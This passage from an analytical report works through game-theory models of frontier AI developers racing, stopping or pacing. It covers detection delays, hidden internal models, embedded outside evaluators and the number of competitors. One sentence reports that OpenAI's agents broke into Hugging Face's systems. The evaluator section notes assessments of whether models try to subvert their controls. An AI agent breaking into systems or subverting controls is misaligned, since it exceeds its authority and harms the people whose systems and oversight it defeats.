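That limits the race, but the chance of disaster is already 78% by the time the frontier reaches 3. If the developers could commit to a common stopping point, they would also count the profit that each one's progress takes from the other, and would stop when 2/(1 + x) = 0.5 + 0.3, at x = 1.5. The chance of disaster would then be 53%. With a discount rate of 0.1, each developer's expected payoff would rise from 15.0 to 18.4. But if only one developer stopped at 1.5, the other would continue to 3, because its gain from progress at 1.5 is 0.8 and the hazard is only 0.5 (own calculations). Instant observation therefore solves the problem of stopping at the ceiling of 3, but below that each developer still wants to continue whatever the other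 does.

The bounds move further apart when being ahead matters more. In one of the paper's examples, the developers split a prize according to their technology, the prize grows with technology at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the split is always even, both bounds are 1.0. If the share responds to technology with a sensitivity of 1, the lower bound is 1.9 and the upper bound is 3.5 (own calculation from the paper's formulas). Rivalry raises the upper bound, while a higher hazard rate lowers both bounds.

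When there is a gap between the bounds, one developer may stop first and the other somewhat later, with both still short of the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh found this pattern in the prize example when the sensitivity was above about 1.8, in an equilibrium where one developer has the role of stopping first. In the August version, they add that both developers stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium if and only if doing so gives each a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier point.

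### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer may not learn right away that its rival has stopped. The paper models this with a detection delay of random length. News of a stop arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news reveals that the rival has stopped but not when. Until it arrives, the developer can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

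The delay weakens the backward induction because a developer that stops at the ceiling can no longer count on its rival to respond immediately. Until the rival finds out, the frontier keeps moving, so the danger continues and the developer that stopped loses profit as it falls behind.

To see how much this matters, Fudenberg and Koh use an example where profit is exp(αx − βy) and the hazard rate λ is constant and greater than α. Progress is never worth its risk, so the ceiling is at the starting point and the race should already be over. They set the discount rate r to 0.1, λ to 1, α to 0.5 and β to 0.25. The following payoffs are in multiples of current profit per unit of time:

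- Both stop now: 1/r, or 10.
- Both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18.
- One stops and the other never responds: 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74 for the one that stopped.

(These values break the paper's stated condition that r be greater than α − β, but the payoffs are finite without it, because λ is greater than α.)

A developer that stops first against a rival that will stop when it finds out gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on the delay. This payoff equals the 1.18 from racing forever when

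ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

If news takes longer than 15 units of time on average, a developer never gains by stopping alone. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which each developer races because the other does, and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this is only the worst equilibrium. Both developers could still stop at once if each expected the other to.

An average delay of 15 units is long, since a continuing race would last one unit on average before disaster. At this threshold, there is a 94% chance that disaster comes before the rival learns that the other developer has stopped (own calculation). Stopping can still make sense because ending the race is worth so much more than continuing it. For the same reason, a more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier. Doubling the hazard rate raises the longest tolerable average delay from 15 to 35 units (own calculation),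 because the extra danger lasts as long as the race continues, but ends at detection if one developer stops. Impatience and larger gains from progress shorten the tolerable delay.

Racing forever also depends on progress continuing to bring gains at the same proportional rate. In the earlier example with the ceiling at 3, the gain 2/(1 + x) shrinks towards zero. However long the news takes to arrive, a developer eventually reaches a point where it would do better by stopping alone, so two developers racing forever can't be an equilibrium (own calculation). They could still go far beyond 3 before reaching that point.

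Even when developers learn that a rival has stopped soon enough to make stopping worthwhile, each would rather stop second. The table compares the payoffs in the exponential example, calculated for this report from the paper's formulas. The developer that stops second is level with its rival when the rival stops, and keeps racing until it finds out.

| Average detection delay | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from stopping second |
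|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 |

The second developer gains a lead over the first during the delay, although both face the same danger. The result is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses by waiting but hopes the other will give in first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals.

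When developers learn quickly that a rival has stopped, the contest to stop second is short. At an average delay of 0.1, stopping second is worth 0.63 more than stopping first. But while both developers hold out, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 per unit of time, so even a tenth of a unit of extra racing loses more than a developer would gain by stopping second (own calculation). As the delay shrinks, so does the advantage of stopping second, but the rate of loss stays the same.

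Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to limit how far the frontier can overshoot the ceiling. In every equilibrium, the expected overshoot is of order 1/ω, meaning that it falls roughly in proportion to the average delay once the delay is short. The result needs two conditions on what happens beyond the ceiling. A rival's progress must keep reducing a developer's profit at some minimum rate, κ, so that holding out together never becomes cheap. And the hazard rate plus the rate of lost profit must never exceed some maximum, Λ, so that a developer that stops first can't lose too much before the news arrives. Detection must also be faster than

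ω* = 2.72 × Λ(r + Λ)/κ.

The expected overshoot is then at most

1/ω + 2.72 × Λ/(κ(ω − ω*)).

In the example with the ceiling at 3, κ is 0.3 and Λ is 0.8. If time is in years and the discount rate is 0.1, the guarantee applies once the average delay is below 56 days. With an average delay of just under four days, the expected overshoot is at most 32 days (own calculation). A bound "of order 1/ω" can therefore be a fairly large multiple of 1/ω, although the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

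### When the rival might never stop

So far, each developer has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping gave it a higher payoff. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each developer is either rational, with the payoffs above, or "crazy", which means it never stops. Neither developer knows which type the other is. Trust is the odds that the rival is rational, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and a 10% chance gives odds of about 0.11.

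In the same exponential example, two rational developers have two ways to end the race if the detection rate is at least β.

One is for a developer to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Let R be the payoff from racing forever, U the payoff from stopping without ever getting a response, and F the payoff from stopping first against a rational rival. The developer gains F − R if the rival is rational and loses R − U if it isn't, so stopping first pays when the odds are at least

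(R − U)/(F − R).

The other way is for both to stop at the same moment, for instance on a date they both expect. A developer then has a new temptation. It can carry on past the date and stop only when it hears that the rival really has stopped. Let J be the payoff when both stop together and W the payoff from waiting for confirmation. If the rival is rational, waiting costs J − W. If the rival never stops, waiting saves R − U, because the developer hasn't let itself fall behind. Stopping on the date pays when the odds are at least

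(R − U)/(J − W).

When news is fairly slow, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, and trust falls into three zones:

- Low trust, with odds too short for either method: every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both developers happen to be rational.
- Medium trust, with odds long enough for stopping together but not for stopping first: rational developers stopping immediately is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.
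- High trust, with odds long enough for stopping first: racing forever is no longer a certain outcome in any equilibrium. The chance that two rational developers do it is at most the square of the odds needed for stopping first divided by the actual odds.

The square is there because the race continues only if neither developer stops. With an average delay of 2, for example, stopping first requires odds of 0.21. If each developer gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, two rational developers race forever with a probability of at most 4% (own calculation).

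Faster detection lowers the requirement for stopping first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it raises the requirement for a plan to stop together, because a developer loses less by waiting for confirmation. In the paper's example the odds are 0.09, meaning that each developer gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. The table shows what happens at those odds. The required odds are this report's own calculations from the formulas.

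| Average detection delay | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.086 | Stopping first can end the race |

At an average delay of 4, a developer that waited for confirmation that its rival had stopped would probably face disaster first, so it keeps to the plan to stop together. Once the delay falls below about 2.3 (ω ≈ 0.43), waiting is safe enough to be the better choice, and the plan fails. Stopping first is not yet worthwhile, so nobody stops. Early stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 (ω ≈ 1.79).

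The developers still can't stop together, since each would wait for confirmation, but one can stop first and the other can follow. The model doesn't determine which one stops first, and each would rather follow. At a delay of 0.5, the formula guarantees only that the probability of two rational developers racing forever is at most 90%. Even with instant detection, this upper bound is 30% at these odds (own calculations). There are better equilibria, in which one developer accepts going first and the race between rational developers always ends, but nothing in the model makes the developers choose such an equilibrium.

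An 8% chance of a rational rival can be enough to stop a race because the example makes stopping together worth 8.5 times as much as racing forever. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the odds needed to stop first under instant detection would rise from 0.05 to 0.15 (own calculation). Fudenberg and Koh conclude that faster detection helps developers that are confident of a response, but can encourage less confident ones to wait for somebody else to move. This reversal is the more important result, and it qualifies any proposal to rely on monitoring alone. In this example, an inspection system that shortened the average delay from 4 to 1 would prevent a race from stopping when it otherwise might have.

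### If stopping is temporary or the danger outlasts development

In the August version, Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is permanent by arguing that a developer would have to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organisation to restart, which might be too expensive over the period that matters. This argument is more plausible for a company that leaves the field than for one that pauses a training run.

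The ceiling depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. The backward induction works because a developer that sees its rival stop knows that the rival is finished. If the rival could restart, the developer might not stop too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that threats to resume could then keep a race going beyond the ceiling. The same threats could also hold both developers to an earlier stopping point that they would jointly prefer, such as the 1.5 in the first example. When stopping is permanent, neither can punish the other for going past that point. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers reversible pauses in a model where developers can vary their speed and may hide new capabilities until deployment.

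The other important assumption is that the danger ends with development. It fits a disaster that strikes while someone is building a more powerful system, but not one that an existing system could cause years later. Fudenberg and Koh work out what changes if the hazard rate stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped. A developer can then no longer escape the existing danger by stopping, only avoid adding to it. It stops once

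g ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which further progress raises the hazard rate.

A high but constant hazard rate now does not stop the race. In the example with the ceiling at 3, the hazard rate is constant, so λ′ is zero. Because progress always raises profit a little, the developers would never stop (own calculation).

A higher level of danger can prolong the race. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and progress raises the hazard rate by 0.1 per unit of time. If the hazard rate is already 0.1, a developer stops once its gain from progress falls to 0.5. If the hazard rate is 0.9, it continues until the gain falls to 0.1 (own calculation). At the higher rate, the developer has less of a future to protect, so it cares less about adding to the danger. But if the danger ends when development does, a uniformly higher hazard rate always brings the ceiling closer.

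Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard rate that depends on both developers' technology rather than only the leader's. A developer that stopped would then make the race somewhat safer for its rival. They conjecture that this could encourage the rival to race for longer, which would make stopping first less attractive even if the rival learned of it immediately.

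## Hidden internal progress when speed can be varied

Leaders of AI companies have mostly talked about slowing down rather than stopping for good. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or developing AI slowly enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. OpenAI's head Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, finished later that month, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two competing developers would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them.

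### Speed, safety and danger

Each developer picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Capability here means what a developer has built so far, so it grows at the speed the developer chooses.

Safety also advances, at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. The safety level at any moment is how much capability alignment research or public institutions can handle. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below that level. If that developer exceeds it, the hazard rate is positive and may rise with the gap. A disaster again leaves both developers with nothing.

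The danger depends on the leading developer's position, whether or not that developer is still moving. If the leader stops 0.2 above the line and g is 0.5, safety takes 0.4 units of time to catch up. At a hazard rate of 0.75, the chance of disaster during that pause is 26% (own calculation).

Profit is again exp(αx − βy), so it rises with a developer's own capability, x, and falls with its rival's, y. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so both developers gain when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

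The worked case below uses α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and g = 0.5, with the same hazard rate λ everywhere above the line. All its figures are own calculations. They rest on one formula: a profit that starts at 1, grows at rate m and faces a hazard rate λ is worth

1/(r + λ − m).

If both developers follow the safety line forever, profit grows at g(α − β) = 0.5 without danger, so each gets 1/2.5 = 0.4. If both race forever from the line, profit grows at α − β = 1 and each gets 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.364 at a hazard rate of λ = 0.75.

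### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategy profiles, each a complete plan for both developers. In the racing profile, both always go at full speed, no matter who is ahead or how far safety has fallen behind.

The pacing profile has more parts, because it must also cover positions away from the line:

- Tied developers race while they are below the line and move at speed g once they reach it.
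- Tied developers above the line pause until safety arrives. If they are too far above it, they race forever instead.
- A developer that is behind races until it catches up.
- A developer that is ahead does whatever pays best, given that its rival is racing to catch up. It may wait immediately, race a little further and then wait, or never wait.

The plan is fairly forgiving. If one developer breaks away and then waits, the other catches up and both go back to pacing.

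Even a short distance above the line can be too far for developers to wait. In the worked case at a hazard rate of 0.75, tied developers will wait only if they are at most 0.042 above the line, which means a pause of 0.085 time units. Beyond that, the danger and lost growth during the pause outweigh the benefit of reaching safety. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a leader far above the line races forever even under the pacing profile. The profile can therefore be an equilibrium without producing any pacing from the developers' starting point.

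When the hazard rate rises with distance from safety, no single number describes the danger of a race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the line worth just as much. If R is the payoff when both race from the line, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − α + β).

In one of their examples, with the same α, β, r and g as above, the hazard rate is 6.41 times the distance above safety and the effective hazard is 0.9. The actual hazard rate starts at zero and passes 0.9 after 0.28 time units (own calculation).

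### Three ranges of hazard

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides the possibilities by effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | In the worked case | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

To find the lower boundary, suppose both developers are pacing on the line and one starts racing forever. Its rival can't go any faster, so the racing developer is always ahead or tied, and the rival's response can't affect the danger. The worst the rival can do is race as well, which leaves the first developer with 1/(2 + λ). This is more than the 0.4 from pacing whenever λ is below 0.5. More generally, racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profit, and a developer gains by breaking away if this exceeds the hazard.

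The upper boundary comes from testing the racing profile instead. Suppose a developer on the safety line has a small lead over a rival that always races. It could slow to speed g for a while and then race again. While slowed, it would avoid all danger, but its profit would grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α, the developer does better by slowing down, and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

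Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that paces until its rival catches up and then races again gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing immediately. At an effective hazard of 1.2, the same slowdown would give it more than racing immediately, 0.322 compared with 0.313 (own calculation).

The boundaries differ by (1 − g)β, the extra loss from slowing down alone. When both developers slow down, each recovers some profit because its rival is also advancing more slowly. Between the boundaries, both would rather pace together than race, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if its rival will race regardless.

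A lower hazard rate can lead to a much higher chance of eventual disaster, because it can make developers race. At a hazard rate of 0.3, each developer's payoff is 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so both race. The chance of disaster is then 26% within one time unit and 95% within ten. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the developers can sustain pacing, and if they do, disaster never happens.

Racing at low risk is rational by the developers' own terms, because they discount the future and a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that developers who also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

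This means that some safety work can encourage racing. If researchers make systems above the line less dangerous and so reduce the hazard rate from 0.6 to 0.4, pacing was possible before, but now each developer would rather race. If researchers speed up the advance of the line instead, pacing gets easier, because a developer gains less from racing when safety is moving almost as fast as the developer can. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3, only racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5, both racing and pacing are when g is 0.8, and only pacing is when g is 0.9 (own calculation).

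Faster safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium, though. If the hazard rate is proportional to the distance above the line, danger also builds up slowly when a developer races at speed 1 and safety moves at 0.9. With the worked values of α, β and r, the racing profile stays an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, as long as the hazard rate is no more than 4 times the distance (own calculation). When the hazard rises with distance, a more patient developer also has more reason to pace, because it gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

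### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem establishes when the racing and pacing profiles are Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each developer's speed depends only on the current position (the two capabilities and the safety line), and its plan is a best reply from every position. The theorem doesn't list every other profile that might be an equilibrium.

Below the lower boundary, Fudenberg and Koh prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium has tied developers pacing along the line forever. To show that they must race forever in every subgame perfect equilibrium, where plans may also depend on past behaviour, they need an extra condition:

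r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

The worked case doesn't meet this condition, because the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is below 3.5 (own calculation). Permanent pacing is impossible there at low risk, but some mixture of racing and waiting might be possible.

Between the boundaries, the developers can sometimes do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races while the other waits, and then they swap. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this can be an equilibrium at a constant hazard rate if r + λ is less than α. Each developer's profit grows so fast during its turn that the growth makes up for the waiting and the danger. The developers in the worked case are too impatient for this, but the result shows that developers who cooperate well won't necessarily cooperate on safety.

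Above the upper boundary, the racing profile fails because a developer with a lead would rather slow down. But if two developers start level and one always races, the other would lose profit by slowing and wouldn't reduce the danger, because its rival would set the frontier anyway. Racing together from a tie therefore remains a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard, though it depends on the empty threat that each developer would still race if it found itself ahead.

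Fudenberg and Koh also prove a limit on the chance of disaster that holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium. A developer can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. If this minimum exceeds the payoff from racing forever, permanent racing can't be an equilibrium outcome. The proof requires r > α and g > 0.5, so it narrowly fails to cover the worked case. With g raised to 0.9, the guarantee rules out permanent racing only once a constant hazard rate exceeds about 14, roughly 70 times the upper boundary of 0.2 (own calculation). A better proof might lower this figure, but for now there is a wide range of hazard rates in which the racing profile fails but nobody has shown that permanent racing is impossible.

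### Capabilities that stay hidden until release

In the model so far, each developer sees its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, which is how long a new capability stays inside the company before release. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is released.

Suppose both have been pacing, with their released models on the safety line, and developer A secretly starts racing at time 0. The rest happens in this order:

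1. Until time L, developer B sees only models that A built while it was pacing, so B keeps pacing.
2. At time L, A releases the first capability it built at the faster speed. B notices and starts racing.
3. B's own faster progress reaches the market at time 2L. By then A has a lead of (1 − g)L, and B can never close it.

B(L) is the payoff from breaking away like this, counted from the first release that the change of speed can affect. With a constant hazard rate, it simplifies to

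B(L) = (1 − w)/k + w/(r − α + β + λ),

where k = r − α + βg + λ and w = exp(−kL). This is a weighted average. The first part, 1/k, is what A would get if B never responded, and the second is what A would get if B responded at once. As the lag grows, w falls and more of the weight moves to the first part.

At a hazard rate of 0.75, the two parts are worth 0.444 and 0.364, and pacing is worth 0.4. Breaking away is therefore worse than pacing if the lag is short and better if it is long. The two strategies have equal payoffs at a lag of about 0.27, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

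| Hazard rate | B(L) with no lag | B(L) at a lag of 0.25 | B(L) at a lag of 0.5 | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.422 | 0.444 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.61 |

Below a hazard rate of 0.5, developers do better by racing than by pacing even when progress is fully visible, so shortening the lag cannot make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 1 or higher, a developer is no better off breaking away, even if its rival never responds. Each developer can therefore pace regardless of how long the lag is or what the other does.

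If these lags are measured in years, the rates must be yearly too. A discount rate of 3 per year would make next year's profit worth only 5% of today's. Dividing r, α, β and the hazard rate by ten gives a more ordinary discount rate of 0.3 per year and makes all the lags ten times longer. The longest tolerable lag at the middle hazard rate is about three months with the original rates and 2.7 years with the smaller ones (own calculation).

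Between the boundaries, developers keep pacing because each threatens to race forever if it sees the other break away. Fudenberg and Koh show that carrying out this threat is worthwhile if the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, whatever a developer believes about its rival's hidden progress. Shortening the lag therefore never makes pacing harder to sustain and can make it easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could make matters worse, but in that model each developer doubted whether its rival was rational.

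Even with no lag, pacing between the boundaries is only one of the equilibria. If two developers each expect the other to race, both will still race.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Fudenberg and Koh infer that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. One way would be to have an outside evaluator work inside the laboratory. Their example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. An evaluator that tracked internal research would in effect shorten or remove the lag. They don't model the evaluator, so this conclusion assumes that it sees the progress and that the rival hears about it.

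A gap between internal and released models certainly exists. Fudenberg and Koh cite as evidence METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators partly because dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. This evidence supports the assumption of a lag but doesn't give a value for L.

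The METR exercise gives some idea of how quickly outsiders might report. Its assessment period ended on 16 March 2026, and the report came out 64 days later, on 19 May. If the rates in the worked case were yearly, that would be a lag of 0.18 years, short enough for pacing at a hazard rate of 0.75 but too long at 0.6 (own calculation). But METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents, not trying to tell each company how fast the others were moving.

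In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November both companies had started, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working as an evaluator.

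OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

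| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
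| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones reached the same conclusion about access. In an NPR report, reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

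Evaluators may not learn much from access alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated and had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Even full access for evaluators wouldn't necessarily shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because a rival would still have to learn about a change of speed soon after it happened. The OpenAI assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish evidence and conclusions about risk because it can't publish everything itself. It gives compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive, and a rival could best judge Anthropic's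 speed from that information. An evaluator could report only whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing the developer's methods, but the companies would first have to agree on a pace and a way to measure it.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so rivals could at least learn what the assessors weren't able to check. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI later released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. Data like this would be closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind than a safety assessment is, if it came out regularly and promptly and covered unreleased models.

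### Assumptions that matter for pacing

In the version with a lag, a hidden model can't cause a disaster until its developer releases it. This assumption doesn't fit the internal dangers that Apollo Research describes well. If internal capability determined the hazard rate from the start, a developer in the worked case with a hazard rate of 0.5 or more wouldn't gain from breaking away to race forever, whatever the lag, because the danger would begin before the extra profit did (own calculation). Secrecy would then be a smaller obstacle to pacing, as long as developers recognised the danger of their own internal models.

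The lag is also fixed and the same for both developers. A real developer chooses when to release a model, and one that wanted a hidden lead could hold its models back for longer, though it would earn nothing from them in the meantime. Information is also assumed to arrive without errors. Because the punishment for breaking away is to race forever, one false report that a developer had broken away would permanently end the cooperation. Evaluators' reports would need to be accurate as well as fast, or the developers would need a milder punishment.

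Fudenberg and Koh model two identical developers with the same top speed. The equal speeds matter for the lower boundary, where a developer that races is certain to stay at the front. A slower developer would have no such guarantee, because a faster rival could pass it and then determine the danger for both.

In the model, safety advances at speed g whatever the developers do. In practice, a pause could speed up safety research by freeing people and computing power for it, which would make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. A pause could also slow that research if it needs more capable models to study, which would make pacing less attractive.

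Finally, both developers in the model know where the safety line is and how large the hazard is. Waiting is worthwhile only when the developers are close to the line, so a small error about where it is could prevent a pause. They may also disagree about the hazard. Suppose one believes the hazard rate is 0.8 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races even if it can see everything its rival does (own calculation). Embedded evaluators might help by giving both developers the same evidence about how dangerous their systems are, though Fudenberg and Koh don't model this.

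## The number of developers

Several companies are already building frontier AI, and more could join them. In the original model, adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when each developer knows only its own capability. In that case, mergers could increase the danger, although they are commonly thought to reduce it.

### The original model with n developers

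Armstrong and colleagues solved all three information cases for any number of developers, n. The safety levels, each capped at 1, are:

- No information: μ/(en) for every developer.
- Private information: x/(1 + e(n − 1)) for a developer with capability x.
- Public information: Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the second most capable developer.

With no information, the gain from a small cut in safety doesn't depend on n, because the cut changes the outcome only when a developer is nearly tied for first place. The loss shrinks as n grows, because each developer wins less often. With private information, a small cut might move a developer ahead of any of its n − 1 rivals, so the balance of gain and loss becomes es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x. With public information, the rule for choosing safety stays the same as n grows, but the average lead falls from a third of μ with two developers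 to a sixth with five.

The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 0.5. All its figures are own calculations from the formulas.

| Importance of capability (μ) | No information, 2 / 5 developers | Private information, 2 / 5 developers | Public information, 2 / 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.047 / 0.040 | 0.120 / 0.265 |
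| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0.021 / 0.005 | 0.081 / 0.187 |

With private information, five developers are more dangerous than two when μ is below about 3.8, and safer when it is above. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks when information is private, and a weak developer is less likely to win when there are more developers.

At μ = 6, for example, a developer with one rival takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5. With four rivals, the threshold rises to 3 because competition is fiercer. The race is dangerous only if every developer is below the threshold, which happens 6.3% of the time with two developers and 3.1% of the time with five. In those dangerous races, the most capable developer tends to be proportionally closer to the threshold when there are five developers than when there are two, so the average chance of disaster is a sixth instead of a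 third.

At μ = 1, no developer is capable enough to take full precautions. As the number of developers rises from two to five, the winner's average capability still increases from 0.67 to 0.83, but its average safety falls from 0.44 to 0.28.

Adding developers lowers the risk only up to a point. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk with private information is lowest with five developers, rises again to 0.04 with ten and reaches 0.46 with twenty (own calculation). With twenty, the capability a developer would need to take full precautions is above the top of the range, so even the most capable developer takes risks.

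Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate two claims about the number of developers. The first is that extra developers strictly increase the danger when information is public or absent. This is true of public information, but without information the risk stays at zero as long as μ is at least en. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero with up to twelve developers and 0.08 with thirteen. The second claim is that extra developers certainly make matters worse when information is private and μ is low. But if enmity is below 1/11, five developers are safer than two at every μ. At e = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 0.68 with two developers and 0.65 with five (own calculations). Developers who hardly mind losing don't respond much to extra rivals, so a larger field mainly produces a more capable winner.

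### Entry and market structure

The original model takes the number of developers as given, but in practice developers decide whether to join, and joining costs money. Suppose nobody knows any developer's capability, e = 1 and μ = 1. Each of n developers then chooses a safety level of 1/n and wins with probability 1/n, so its expected payoff is 1/n². If joining costs slightly less than 0.25, two developers join and the risk is 0.50. If it costs slightly less than 0.04, five join and the risk is 0.80 (own calculation). Each newcomer considers its own chance of winning but not that its entry will lead the others to take fewer precautions.

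*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies market structure directly. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone, but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

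They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms still race even when the market is larger than this. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

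Suppose, for example, that AGI ends in doom 60% of the time whoever builds it. Every firm gets a payoff of −1 from doom, while a safe AGI gives its builder 1 and the others 0. A firm's expected payoff is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if it wins and −0.6 if another firm wins. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that can't stop the others does better by racing. The original model can't show this, because it has no outcome in which nobody builds the AI.

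When firms get more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed. A general limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

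Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public project can help, so who joins matters as well as how many. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

The original model gives this idea less support. Suppose a private leader has capability 0.9, its rival has 0.3, everyone knows both numbers, and e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Now add a public project with capability 1.5 that always takes full precautions, for a score of 0.5. The private leader can still win, but only by cutting its safety to 0.4. It would let the public project win only if its enmity towards that project were below 0.6 (own calculation). A public project with capability below 1.3 would have no effect.

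### When each newcomer brings its own computers

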